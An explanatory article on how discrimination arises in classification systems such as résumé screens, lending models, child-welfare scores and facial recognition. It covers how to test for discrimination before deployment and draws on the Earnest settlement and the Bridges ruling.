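# Testing classifiers for discrimination before deployment: process failures, shared standards and executive responsibility

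## Classifiers, classification systems and two kinds of discrimination

A classifier is a function that takes recorded facts about a person and returns a score or a decision. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applicants into groups such as "interview" and "reject". Because these decisions can deny people credit or work, the law in many countries forbids basing them on race, sex, age, disability and certain other characteristics, which lawyers call protected attributes. An organisation can test a classifier for discrimination before using it, much as it tests for accuracy. Deciding what to test for, who must request the test and who is responsible if nobody does involves law and management as much as statistics.

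A résumé screen illustrates the parts of a classifier. The employer starts with training data, in this case past applications and their outcomes. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) uses 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms, with a record of whether each applicant got a callback. The callback is the target, the outcome the classifier has to predict. The features are the information about an applicant that the developers give the classifier, such as years of experience, a degree or the words on the résumé. A learning algorithm finds the weights on the features that best reproduce the past callbacks. The result is a function *f* that turns a new applicant's features *x* into a score *f(x)*, often an estimated probability of a callback. Someone then picks a cut-off *t*, and the employer interviews applicants with *f(x)* ≥ *t* and rejects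 the rest.

The target in this example is what recruiters did, not competence at the job, so a classifier that predicted callbacks perfectly would also reproduce the recruiters' prejudices perfectly. The employer chooses the cut-off *t* rather than learning it from the data. An employer with 200 applicants and room for 20 interviews sets *t* just below the twentieth-highest score. One with room for only 10 sets *t* higher and turns away ten more people, even though *f* is the same.

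*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative design, a CV sorter at a Dutch platform for academic vacancies that never trains on past hiring. The software strips names, contact details, birth dates and national identifiers from each CV and turns the remaining text into 384 numbers. Once a committee member has marked three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, the software fits a small regression model to those judgments. It then scores each CV from 0 to 100, and fixed cut-offs turn the scores into priority levels. The committee uses these levels as a reading order and makes every decision itself.

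### The classifier and the system around it

The classifier in that sorter is the part that turns a CV into a score. The redaction software, the screen that displays the ranking, the button that suggests which CV to label next and the committee are all outside it. In *Conscientious Classification*, Brian d'Alessandro, Cathy O'Neil and Tom LaGatta (2017) call the whole arrangement a classification system, which consists of the classifier and the technology, rules and people that put its output to use. They argue that a classifier discriminates only as part of such a human process.

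The article came out in the journal *Big Data* in June 2017. A free copy followed in July 2019, so it can be mistaken for a 2019 paper. Its subtitle calls it a data scientist's guide, and the three wrote it because most research on the subject came from outside their profession and gave practitioners little to act on. O'Neil, a mathematician, had published the book *Weapons of Math Destruction* the year before. She was already following the legal side in October 2014, when she recommended a law article in a mathbabe post of the same name, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), and told her readers that existing anti-discrimination law was not equipped for the problem. That article, Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), is one of the foundations of the 2017 guide.

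Mohammadi and colleagues found a harmless example of the difference between a classifier and the system built around it. Their first "suggest next" button opened the CV about which the model was least certain, a textbook method. In simulations with synthetic CVs and 120 labels, a committee that followed the button had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant candidates, compared with 69% when CVs were picked at random. The two rankings were of similar quality (their correlations with the true order were 0.91 and 0.95). The extra reading came from the button, which kept opening CVs the committee would otherwise have skipped, so a test of the ranking alone would have missed most of it. Discrimination can also arise from how a system uses a classifier's scores. An employer can use the same scores to set a reading order or to reject candidates automatically, with very different results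 for a candidate near the bottom.

D'Alessandro and colleagues follow the human process stage by stage to find out where it goes wrong. They borrow the stages from the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), a standard their readers already knew. DaimlerChrysler, SPSS and NCR conceived it in late 1996 and developed it with the insurer OHRA and money from the European Commission. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) divides a project into six phases.

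1. *Business understanding.* The team finds out what the client wants and turns it into something a model can predict. For a résumé screen, "hire better engineers" becomes "predict who gets a callback". Chapman and colleagues warn that a team which neglects this step may spend its effort "producing the right answers to the wrong questions". They also want legal issues on the list of requirements from the start.
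2. *Data understanding.* The team collects the past applications and explores them. It looks for errors and missing values and at how important sub-populations differ.
3. *Data preparation.* The team settles which records and which features go into the model and writes down its reasons. Removing names from résumés belongs here.
4. *Modelling.* The team picks a technique, sets part of the data aside, fits the model to the rest and measures its errors on the part it set aside.
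5. *Evaluation.* The team goes back to the business objectives, reviews the steps that led to the model and looks for any important issue it has neglected. The phase ends with a decision on whether to use the result.
6. *Deployment.* The model enters the organisation's daily decisions, with a plan for monitoring and maintenance.

The order of the phases is loose, and teams often go back one or two. Chapman and colleagues note that in many cases the customer, not the analyst, deploys the model. The recruiters who run a résumé screen may therefore never have met the people who chose its target.

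### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The protected attributes vary by field. According to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, the main employment statute covers race, colour, religion, sex, national origin and pregnancy, while the credit statute also covers marital status, age and receipt of public assistance. The chapter gives an example from the 1970s, when lenders made women reapply for credit after they married, usually in the husband's name. A résumé screen that deducted points from applicants for being women would also be disparate treatment.

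Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks an adequate justification. It does not require ill will. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) takes its example from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case in which the US Supreme Court established the doctrine. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which left few of its Black employees eligible. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. If the work had required what a diploma certifies, the same gap between Black and white employees would not have been enough to establish disparate impact. European and UK law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. In the United States, the scope of disparate impact has changed since 2025.

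Jung and colleagues consider disparate impact the better fit for algorithms. Developers rarely feed race into a lending or medical model, so an audit for disparate treatment will typically find, correctly, that race had no direct effect on the decisions, even though the model can still cause harm. However, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that a neutral-looking feature can carry the same information as race or sex, and that one can argue that a model built on such features commits disparate treatment as well.

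### Why proxies survive when the protected attribute is gone

A proxy is a permitted feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. Postcode is the usual example. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loan data containing nothing about skin colour. If postcode correlates with racial origin, a model that marks down certain postcodes also marks down certain racial groups. In the United States, banks helped create this correlation. For decades they limited mortgages in particular neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, which helped to segregate cities. Barocas and Selbst use the computer science term "redundant encodings" for cases where information about race remains in other columns after the race column is deleted.

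Sharma distinguishes a simple proxy, one feature that reveals the group, from a complex proxy, a set of features that reveal it together. Even a simple proxy can be hard to spot. Suppose half the applicants are women, and one woman in a hundred lists a women's rowing club but no man does. The correlation between that feature and sex is only about 0.07, yet the feature reveals those few women's sex as clearly as if they had stated it on the application.

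Complex proxies are even harder to detect, because each feature looks harmless on its own. Suppose a phrase appears twice as often on women's résumés as on men's. If half the applicants are women, finding the phrase raises the odds that an applicant is a woman from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%, which is weak evidence. Finding five such phrases raises the odds to 2⁵ = 32:1, or 97%, if the phrases occur independently of one another within each gender.

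In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found both kinds in one experiment. They wrote résumés for jobs in Singapore, left out the names, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups, and asked language models to guess the applicant's ethnicity and gender. Languages alone were enough to guess ethnicity. One model scored about 0.97 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.13 without any of the added details. Guessing gender took several clues. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, no better than with no added details, and rose to 0.77 after adding activities, 0.86 after also adding volunteering and 0.98 after also adding hobbies.

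Tan and colleagues chose their details from common stereotypes, so the guessing was easier than it would be with ordinary applicants. Parasurama and Sedoc used real résumés. They paired men's and women's résumés with similar experience, education and skills, and trained a model to tell them apart. They measured the chance that the model could pick out the woman's résumé when given one from a randomly chosen man and one from a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.85 on the full text, 0.78 without names and other identifiers, and 0.75 without hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress". A more powerful model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text, so redaction that works against one model may not work against a more powerful one.

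They could reduce the figure to 0.54, but only by deleting the 40,000 most revealing words, and they did not retrain the model on the remaining text, so a new model might have found more. Somewhere below 0.7, the deletions also began to make the callback predictions worse. Nobody can simply remove every proxy, because the same words often carry information about both the job and the person's sex. Mohammadi and colleagues had a related problem, in which controlling one proxy made another more important. In their synthetic CVs, length revealed which candidates the generator had meant to be strong. When they held length roughly constant, the number of well-known publication venues revealed it instead.

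Still, a proxy in the data does not prove that anyone is harmed by it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine language models résumés that all declared the same language and differed only in a few sentences about community work and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time on average. Yet when they scored the résumés for suitability, the common difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a small effect on shortlisting. Tan and colleagues used other models and stronger cues, and did find differences. Résumés with Chinese male markers ranked highest most often, and those with Malay and Indian markers tended to rank lowest. An employer could not have predicted from the list of features which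 of these results to expect from its own screen, so it has to measure the screen's decisions.

### From the standard to the decision to deploy

D'Alessandro and colleagues argue that the worst mistake a team can make in evaluation is not to measure discrimination at all. They say responsibility starts with the data scientist who did not run the test and extends up to the executives.

D'Alessandro and colleagues propose that, before calculating anything, a team agree on legal and ethical standards and write down what counts as discrimination in the application and how large a difference it will tolerate. The team then chooses a discrimination metric, the number that measures the difference between groups. In a résumé screen, that might be the share of women who get an interview divided by the share of men. This order matters because a team that picks its metric after seeing the results can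 always pick a flattering one. With the metric and its limit fixed, the team runs discrimination unit tests, named after the small repeatable checks that programmers run on each piece of a program. Someone with the authority to hold the classifier back then uses the results to decide whether to deploy it.

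## How the human process around a classifier produces discrimination

Before a team has a classifier to test, people have chosen what it predicts and whose records it learns from. People then set the cut-off and decide when staff may depart from the score, and the results go back into the training data for the next model. *Conscientious Classification* treats each of these steps as a possible cause of discrimination, which can happen without anyone intending it. Researchers have measured the effects of targets, training data and overrides, but the guide's account of feedback is based on reasoning about how the systems work.

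### What to predict

The target is often a substitute for what the organisation wants to measure, such as medical bills for illness or years in the job for good work. This leads to discrimination when the substitute is a less accurate measure for one group than for another. For example, women may leave a firm sooner than equally capable men because the workplace is less pleasant for them, and a model that predicts length of service will then give women lower scores.

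The best-known case comes from American health care, where health systems used commercial software to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product and found that it predicted patients' costs, not how ill they were. Costs are a poor guide to need when access to care is unequal. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so had higher costs. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

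An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because the software worked as designed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the case, found that the classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The flaw shows up only when someone compares the scores with a second measure of need. The study also tested a method for choosing the least biased of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions), and 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify it. The manufacturer of the original product confirmed the problem on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with chronic conditions, which cut the bias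 by 86% on one measure.

Developers can also have sound statistical reasons for choosing a target that departs from the model's purpose. PredPol and similar products forecast where crime will occur so that police can send more patrols there. A city may care most about violent crime, but violent crimes are too rare in any one small area in any one week to give a model enough examples. Developers can get more examples by adding nuisance crimes such as loitering and panhandling. If a city records twenty nuisance crimes for each violent one, about 95% of the events in the combined target are nuisance crimes, and the model mostly learns where those occur. *Conscientious Classification* warns that nuisance crimes fall disproportionately on poorer and minority neighbourhoods and may be only weakly related to violence. It suggests weighting violent crimes more heavily in training. In this example,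 each violent crime would need to count twenty times as much as a nuisance crime for the two types to have equal weight overall.

### Whose records to use

Even a well-chosen target gives misleading results if the records cover groups unevenly. For example, two groups of employees might both arrive late on 10% of days, but a prejudiced manager checks the first group on half of all days and the second on one day in ten. The records then show lateness on 5% of the first group's days and 1% of the second's, and a model trained on them will rate the first group as late five times as often.

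Having too few records from a group causes a different problem. If 10,000 loan records include 300 from one group, and 2% of borrowers default, the model has about six defaults to learn from in that group. With so few cases, most learning algorithms rely on the general pattern, which mostly reflects the larger groups. Groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women, have even fewer records.

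People often blame biased programmers for biased predictions, and Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran an experiment to find out whether programmers or data matter more. About 400 machine learning engineers, mostly from a university bootcamp but including 60 freelancers, each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from biographical details on a job application. They applied it to 20,000 new people whose real test results the researchers knew. The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

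- The first received training data with realistic sample selection problems, so that the people in it did not represent the population.
- The second received data without those problems.
- The third received the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for sample selection.

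Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance. They collected 8.2 million predictions, including some for pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

Most of the bias came from the training data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when they had it. The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by making their predictions less erratic, not by reducing bias. The technical paper helped the engineers who understood it. Most who received it did not follow its advice, and they produced worse algorithms than engineers who received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But averaging a man's predictions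 with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, because two men's errors tended to coincide.

The experiment gives executives little evidence that a more diverse team and a memo about bias will fix a classifier. However, it used only one task, and most of the engineers had little work experience. The comparison between data and programmers also depends on how flawed the researchers made the data.

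### Where to set the cut-off

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a classifier called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The first version had two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each gave a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score in the family. They treated 15 and above as a recommendation to investigate and 9 and below as a recommendation not to. A score of 18 or more on the foster-care model marked the case for mandatory investigation.

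*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports how many of 17,292 Black and 15,596 white children fell into each band. From these counts, we can calculate what the disparity would have been if the county had investigated automatically at each of three levels.

| Children investigated | Black children | White children | Difference | Ratio |
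|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory band only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points | 1.56 |
| All with high scores (15–20) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 1.36 |
| All with medium or high scores (10–20) | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 points | 1.18 |

The scores are the same in every row. The strictest rule would disturb the fewest families but leave Black children the most over-represented relative to white children, while the middle rule produces the largest gap in percentage points. The models cannot determine which rule is right, because that depends on how a county weighs a needless investigation against a missed case of abuse, and on whether a real difference in risk justifies some of the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) similarly shows that in criminal courts, a risk score that meets a particular fairness criterion can still have a disparate impact if judges punish high-risk defendants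 more severely.

### When staff may override the score

In Allegheny, a caseworker gathered information and made a recommendation, and a supervisor who saw the software's score made the decision. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared about two years of these decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored in the high band. The policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions. Through observation and interviews, the researchers found that staff considered everything they knew about a family and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

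The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and supplied a new set. Stapleton and colleagues reran the analysis and found gaps of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the workers, so the main result held. But the accuracy comparison reversed. In the first analysis, the tool's recommendations were accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers' decisions for 46.5%. On the new data, the tool's recommendations were accurate for 48.4% and the workers' decisions for 50.4%.

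In the rerun, staff investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the county introduced the tool, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was 7.1 points. The workers avoided a disparity that full automation would have created, but with the tool they did little better than they had without it. Other things changed over the same period, so even that small improvement may have had another cause.

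Workers' resistance to a classifier's scores may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the tool's scores more closely than colleagues who had made screening decisions before it was introduced. An agency with high turnover could therefore lose the people most willing to disagree with the tool.

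A randomised trial in Colorado found that a tool can also reduce disparities in the workers' own decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children reported to one county over 17 months. For roughly half of the families, chosen at random, the teams deciding whom to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated the two groups at similar rates. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the true effect could be much smaller. Across all children, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. Grimon and Mills also estimated that following the score automatically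 would have worsened disparities for Hispanic and low-income children, so the teams seem to have corrected the tool as well.

In other settings, people added to the disparity. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online to predict whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Each participant judged 25 defendants, for a total of 13,850 predictions. Some saw only a description of each defendant, and the rest also saw the prediction of a model that left out race and gender. For each defendant, Green and Chen measured the influence of the model as

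*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *r* is the model's prediction, *c* the average guess of people who did not see it and *t* the average guess of people who did. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its prediction.

When the model's prediction was lower than participants' own guess, it influenced them about equally for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants, 25.9% more than the 0.54 for white defendants. If participants would have guessed 30% on their own and the model predicts 50%, their average guess rises to about 44% for a Black defendant and 41% for a white one. Participants also guessed higher than the model for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white ones. Once Green and Chen accounted for criminal records, race itself did not explain these higher guesses.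 Participants were reacting to prior arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants.

The score made people more accurate. It lowered their rate of false alarms from 17.7% to 14.8%, but the model's rate alone was 10.1%, and participants could not tell how accurate or fair the model was. The participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently, though not necessarily better. Cheng and colleagues describe Albright's study of bail hearings, in which judges' departures from a risk tool made outcomes more racially unequal than either the tool's recommendations or the judges' own earlier decisions.

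People may also simply copy a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people a job description and five résumés and asked them to choose three candidates within four minutes. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group. The AI recommendations were simulated, which let the researchers set the bias themselves. For high-status jobs, the estimated chance that a participant would choose more white candidates was:

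- 49.3% with no recommendation
- 48.8% when the AI recommended one candidate from each group
- 90.4% when it recommended only the white candidates
- 9.3% when it recommended only the others

People who thought poorly of the recommendations still shifted towards them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand appeared to make participants choose candidates who defied stereotypes about 13% more often, but no direct comparison with participants who took the test afterwards was statistically significant.

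Differences in information may explain part of the contrast with the child-welfare workers. Wilson and colleagues had matched the qualified candidates so closely that participants had little basis for disagreeing with the AI. Green and Chen's participants saw the same five facts as the model, plus race and gender. The child-welfare teams in Colorado knew what the caller had just alleged, which was information the model lacked. Someone with relevant information that the classifier lacks has a reason to override it and some chance of being right. Albright's judges presumably had such information too, which suggests that it is not enough to prevent discrimination.

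### Which outcomes return as training data

Once a classifier is in use, its decisions affect what the organisation records. Police usually learn of violent crimes because someone calls them, but they record nuisance crimes mostly when officers see them. Suppose two districts each have 100 nuisance crimes a month, and the department habitually sends 60% of its patrols to the first. If officers see crimes in proportion to their presence, they record 60 in the first district and 40 in the second. A model that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will keep sending 60% of them to the first district, and the data will never show that both districts have the same number of crimes. If the department instead sends 70% of patrols to whichever district ranks higher, next month's records will show 70 crimes in the first district and 30 in the second, and the model's ranking will appear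 correct.

*Conscientious Classification* describes this loop but doesn't measure it in any police department. In a related study of court defendants scored by COMPAS, a widely used tool for predicting reoffending, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found racial disparities in the time to re-arrest even among people with identical scores. Re-arrest depends on the actions of both police and defendants, so a tool trained on these records can learn patterns from both.

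In hiring, the problem is missing data. Kronos, a workforce software company, sold employers a screening test for hourly jobs. The test asked applicants how much they agreed with statements such as "Sometimes, I need a push to get started on my work", and used their answers to predict productivity and how long they would stay. *Conscientious Classification* argues that personality is a poor predictor of productivity but may reveal mental illness, a protected characteristic under employment law. A legal challenge under the Americans with Disabilities Act was under way when the guide was published.

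An employer that screens applicants with a test learns only how well the people it hires do. If it hires 100 of 1,000 applicants and 80 do well, it knows that the test was right about 80% of those it passed, but not how many good workers it rejected. If 120 of the 1,000 would have done well, the test passed two thirds of them, and if 400 would have, it passed a fifth. The employer's records would look the same in both cases. When the test screens out most people with a particular disability, the next model trained on those records has almost no examples of such people succeeding and keeps rejecting them. The employer could learn how many good workers it is missing by hiring some low-scoring applicants, but it would risk more of them doing badly.

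### Does the classifier itself discriminate?

*Conscientious Classification* claims that "a classifier does not itself discriminate." This is true by definition if discrimination means treating a person badly, since an unused function can't deny anyone a job. But the function can still be at fault, along with the process around it, and the claim is easily misread as denying this.

The guide itself undermines the second reading. It refers elsewhere to "a discriminating classifier", and its check for disparate treatment can be run without considering the classifier's surroundings. The tester gives the classifier pairs of records that differ only in the protected attribute and averages the differences in its decisions. Cowgill and colleagues did much the same when they changed only a candidate's gender. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues for the opposing view, that algorithms themselves can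 be biased, and says that earlier work avoided the question by discussing only biased datasets. But it also holds that bias depends on context, since an algorithm suited to one task may be biased in another.

Some disparities in a model also remain whatever its users do with the score. In the health-care case, wherever a hospital set the cut-off, the patients just above it would have included white people less ill than Black people just below. The score predicted cost, so staff would have needed other medical information to judge how ill a patient was. Language models that rank résumés can have a similar flaw. *BiasLab* (2026) cites earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan in which such models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases. When Wilson and colleagues based their simulated recommendations on the measured preferences of three real models, participants chose white candidates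 at about the rate the AI recommended them, so human review removed almost none of the bias.

A bias inside a model can at least be inspected. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can therefore make discrimination easier to detect. A manager may not know, or may not admit, why she rejected someone. The law can require developers to keep the model, its training data and a record of the outcome it was trained to predict. An investigator can then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the result changes. Cowgill and colleagues similarly note that researchers rarely get the "source code" of human decisions, or even a random sample of them. But inspecting a model requires access, which a company selling a screening test may refuse. Inspection also doesn't show how people will use the model. Green and Chen's model left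 out race and its predictions were well calibrated, so an auditor looking at the model alone would have had no reason to expect people to give its warnings more weight for Black defendants.

The claim is right only about responsibility. People chose to predict costs, to count loitering alongside robbery and to train only on people they had hired, and they could have chosen differently. A team still needs to test the classifier alone, because reviewers may leave its disparities uncorrected, and then test the final decisions, because reviewers may add disparities of their own.

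## Putting classifiers into use without testing for discrimination

Earnest Operations, an American student lender, used both a classifier and human reviewers to decide on loans. Massachusetts alleged that the company had tested neither for discrimination. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change how it builds and checks its models (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 10 July 2025). It denied the allegations and admitted nothing. No court ruled on the facts, so the account below is the state's, taken from the settlement document (Massachusetts Attorney General, *Assurance of Discontinuance*).

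### What Massachusetts alleged against Earnest

Earnest makes new student loans and refinances old ones. Its automated process had three stages. The first two included "knockout rules", fixed conditions that an applicant had to meet to avoid automatic refusal. At the last stage, a model produced a risk score, which was used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate.

The refinancing model began as a scorecard, for which people at Earnest chose the variables and weights they expected to predict default. One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults at a particular college. Two applicants with the same income, debts and repayment history could get different scores because they had gone to different colleges. The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white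 ones, in both approvals and loan terms, but the settlement document does not give the size of the difference. Earnest removed the variable in September 2017. The risk of using it was well known in the industry. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) recall in *Disparate Impact Lives*, a client note from the law firm Paul Hastings, that the federal government and private plaintiffs had objected to its use until lenders changed their practices.

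Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, individual underwriters could override it on the decision and the price. They had no written rules for overrides and did not routinely record their reasons. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that certain careers and degrees predict a high income. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

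Earnest launched new student loans in 2019 and designed its model for them at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Like a résumé screen trained on recruiters' callbacks, the new model could preserve the underwriters' preferences even after they lost the power to act on them.

The state also alleged faults outside the models. Until June 2023, Earnest used a knockout rule to refuse anyone without at least a green card before looking at their ability to repay, which the state said risked discrimination by national origin. Staff who refused an application had to pick the reason from a drop-down menu that at times left out variables the models used, including some about education. When the real reason was missing, they picked another, so an applicant whose college had counted against them might never have found out.

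The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, nor had it tested the effect of certain individual variables or its underwriters' decisions. Earnest's compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the fair lending policy. According to the state, no employee ever sent one, and Earnest evidently went on using criteria without them.

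### What Earnest agreed to do

The settlement requires Earnest to set up a testing programme with people responsible for running it:

- *Oversight.* Earnest must create an internal team and appoint a chair who is responsible for its work, including the fair lending tests, the inventory of models and the documentation.
- *Annual tests.* These cover both the underwriting models and the knockout rules.
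- *Retests.* Earnest must define events that trigger an additional test. The settlement's examples include a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, and a change in regulators' guidance or industry practice.
- *Model inventory.* For each model, Earnest must record the algorithm, the training and test data, the parameters, the dates of use and the test results.
- *Application records.* Earnest must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it, the decision and the price, and whether a borrower later fell behind or defaulted.
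- *Staff concerns.* Anyone at the company must be able to report possible bias to the oversight team without repercussions, and the team needs a process for responding.
- *Human underwriting.* Where underwriters still exercise discretion, Earnest must train them, review their decisions every year and put controls on overrides.

Earnest also had to stop using the Cohort Default Rate, a school-ranking variable and the green-card rule. It has 180 days to review its own compliance, 90 more to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the state. It must then submit annual reports for three years.

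The application records would let a tester separate the model's effect from the underwriters', which was impossible while nobody recorded overrides. Earnest has to run tests every year, but the settlement does not set how large a difference between groups counts as a failure, so Earnest has to decide that itself.

Massachusetts treated the failure to take reasonable precautions, including testing, as an unfair or deceptive practice in itself under its consumer protection law. Because Earnest settled, no judge considered whether that was correct. In Britain, the Court of Appeal has ruled on a similar question under a different law.

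### Why failing to investigate was enough in *Bridges*

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged the practice after two deployments in Cardiff, in December 2017 and March 2018. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on several grounds. Some concerned privacy, and another was the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires a public authority to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination.

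Bridges complained that the police had never properly found out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was. The lower court had rejected this complaint because nothing suggested a fault in this particular product. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning "put the cart before the horse". The duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision, and is meant to stop it from overlooking information it should consider. If the duty applied only once evidence of bias appeared, an authority could avoid it by never looking for evidence. The authority needs to take only reasonable steps, but it must take them before it adopts a policy and keep the matter under review afterwards. The police had carried out only an initial equality assessment, in April 2017.

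The police argued that the system was safe because two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree on a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The judges answered that people also misidentify strangers, and that the police could not tell from this check whether the software was biased.

The police also had statistics from one of their officers, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false, and of the 102 for women, 84 were false. About 98% of both the true and the false matches were of people he classed as white north European. He concluded that he had seen no bias. But these figures cover only people who set off an alert, and the police had deleted the data on almost everyone else as a privacy safeguard, so his counts are consistent with very different error rates. If 40,000 men and 40,000 women had walked past, the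 software would have wrongly flagged 0.31% of the men and 0.21% of the women. If the crowd had instead been 60,000 men and 20,000 women, the same counts would give rates of 0.21% and 0.42%, and women would have been twice as likely as men to be wrongly flagged.

A witness for the manufacturer said that its training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. An expert for Bridges replied that nobody could rule out bias on that basis. The judges did not decide between them. They accepted that the secrecy might be understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier and had never satisfied themselves, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. They did not accept that running the system as a trial excused this, since a trial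 is a good time to collect such information.

The only remedy was a declaration that the police had broken the law. The equality duty applies to public bodies, not private companies, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out, so a British bank could not lose a case on this ground. But under the ruling, a public authority cannot use a lack of evidence of bias as a defence if it never looked for any.

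### How common the omission is

Some of the best figures come from American hospitals, which use predictive models to identify patients at risk, among other purposes. Paige Nong and colleagues published a study of this practice in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 65% of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had checked them for bias.

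A later analysis by ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, suggests that at least some of the other 56% had also checked for bias. It separated hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some or a few.

| Hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
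| Checked all or most for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |

Nong's 44% therefore probably refers to hospitals that checked all or most of their models. The share checking at least some models for bias hardly changed, from 73% to 74%, but more of those hospitals now check most of their models. In 2024, another 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital checked for bias, although the survey asks for the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. That leaves about 5% who reported that their hospital did not check. The figures are self-reported, and only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, so the real rate of testing may well be lower.

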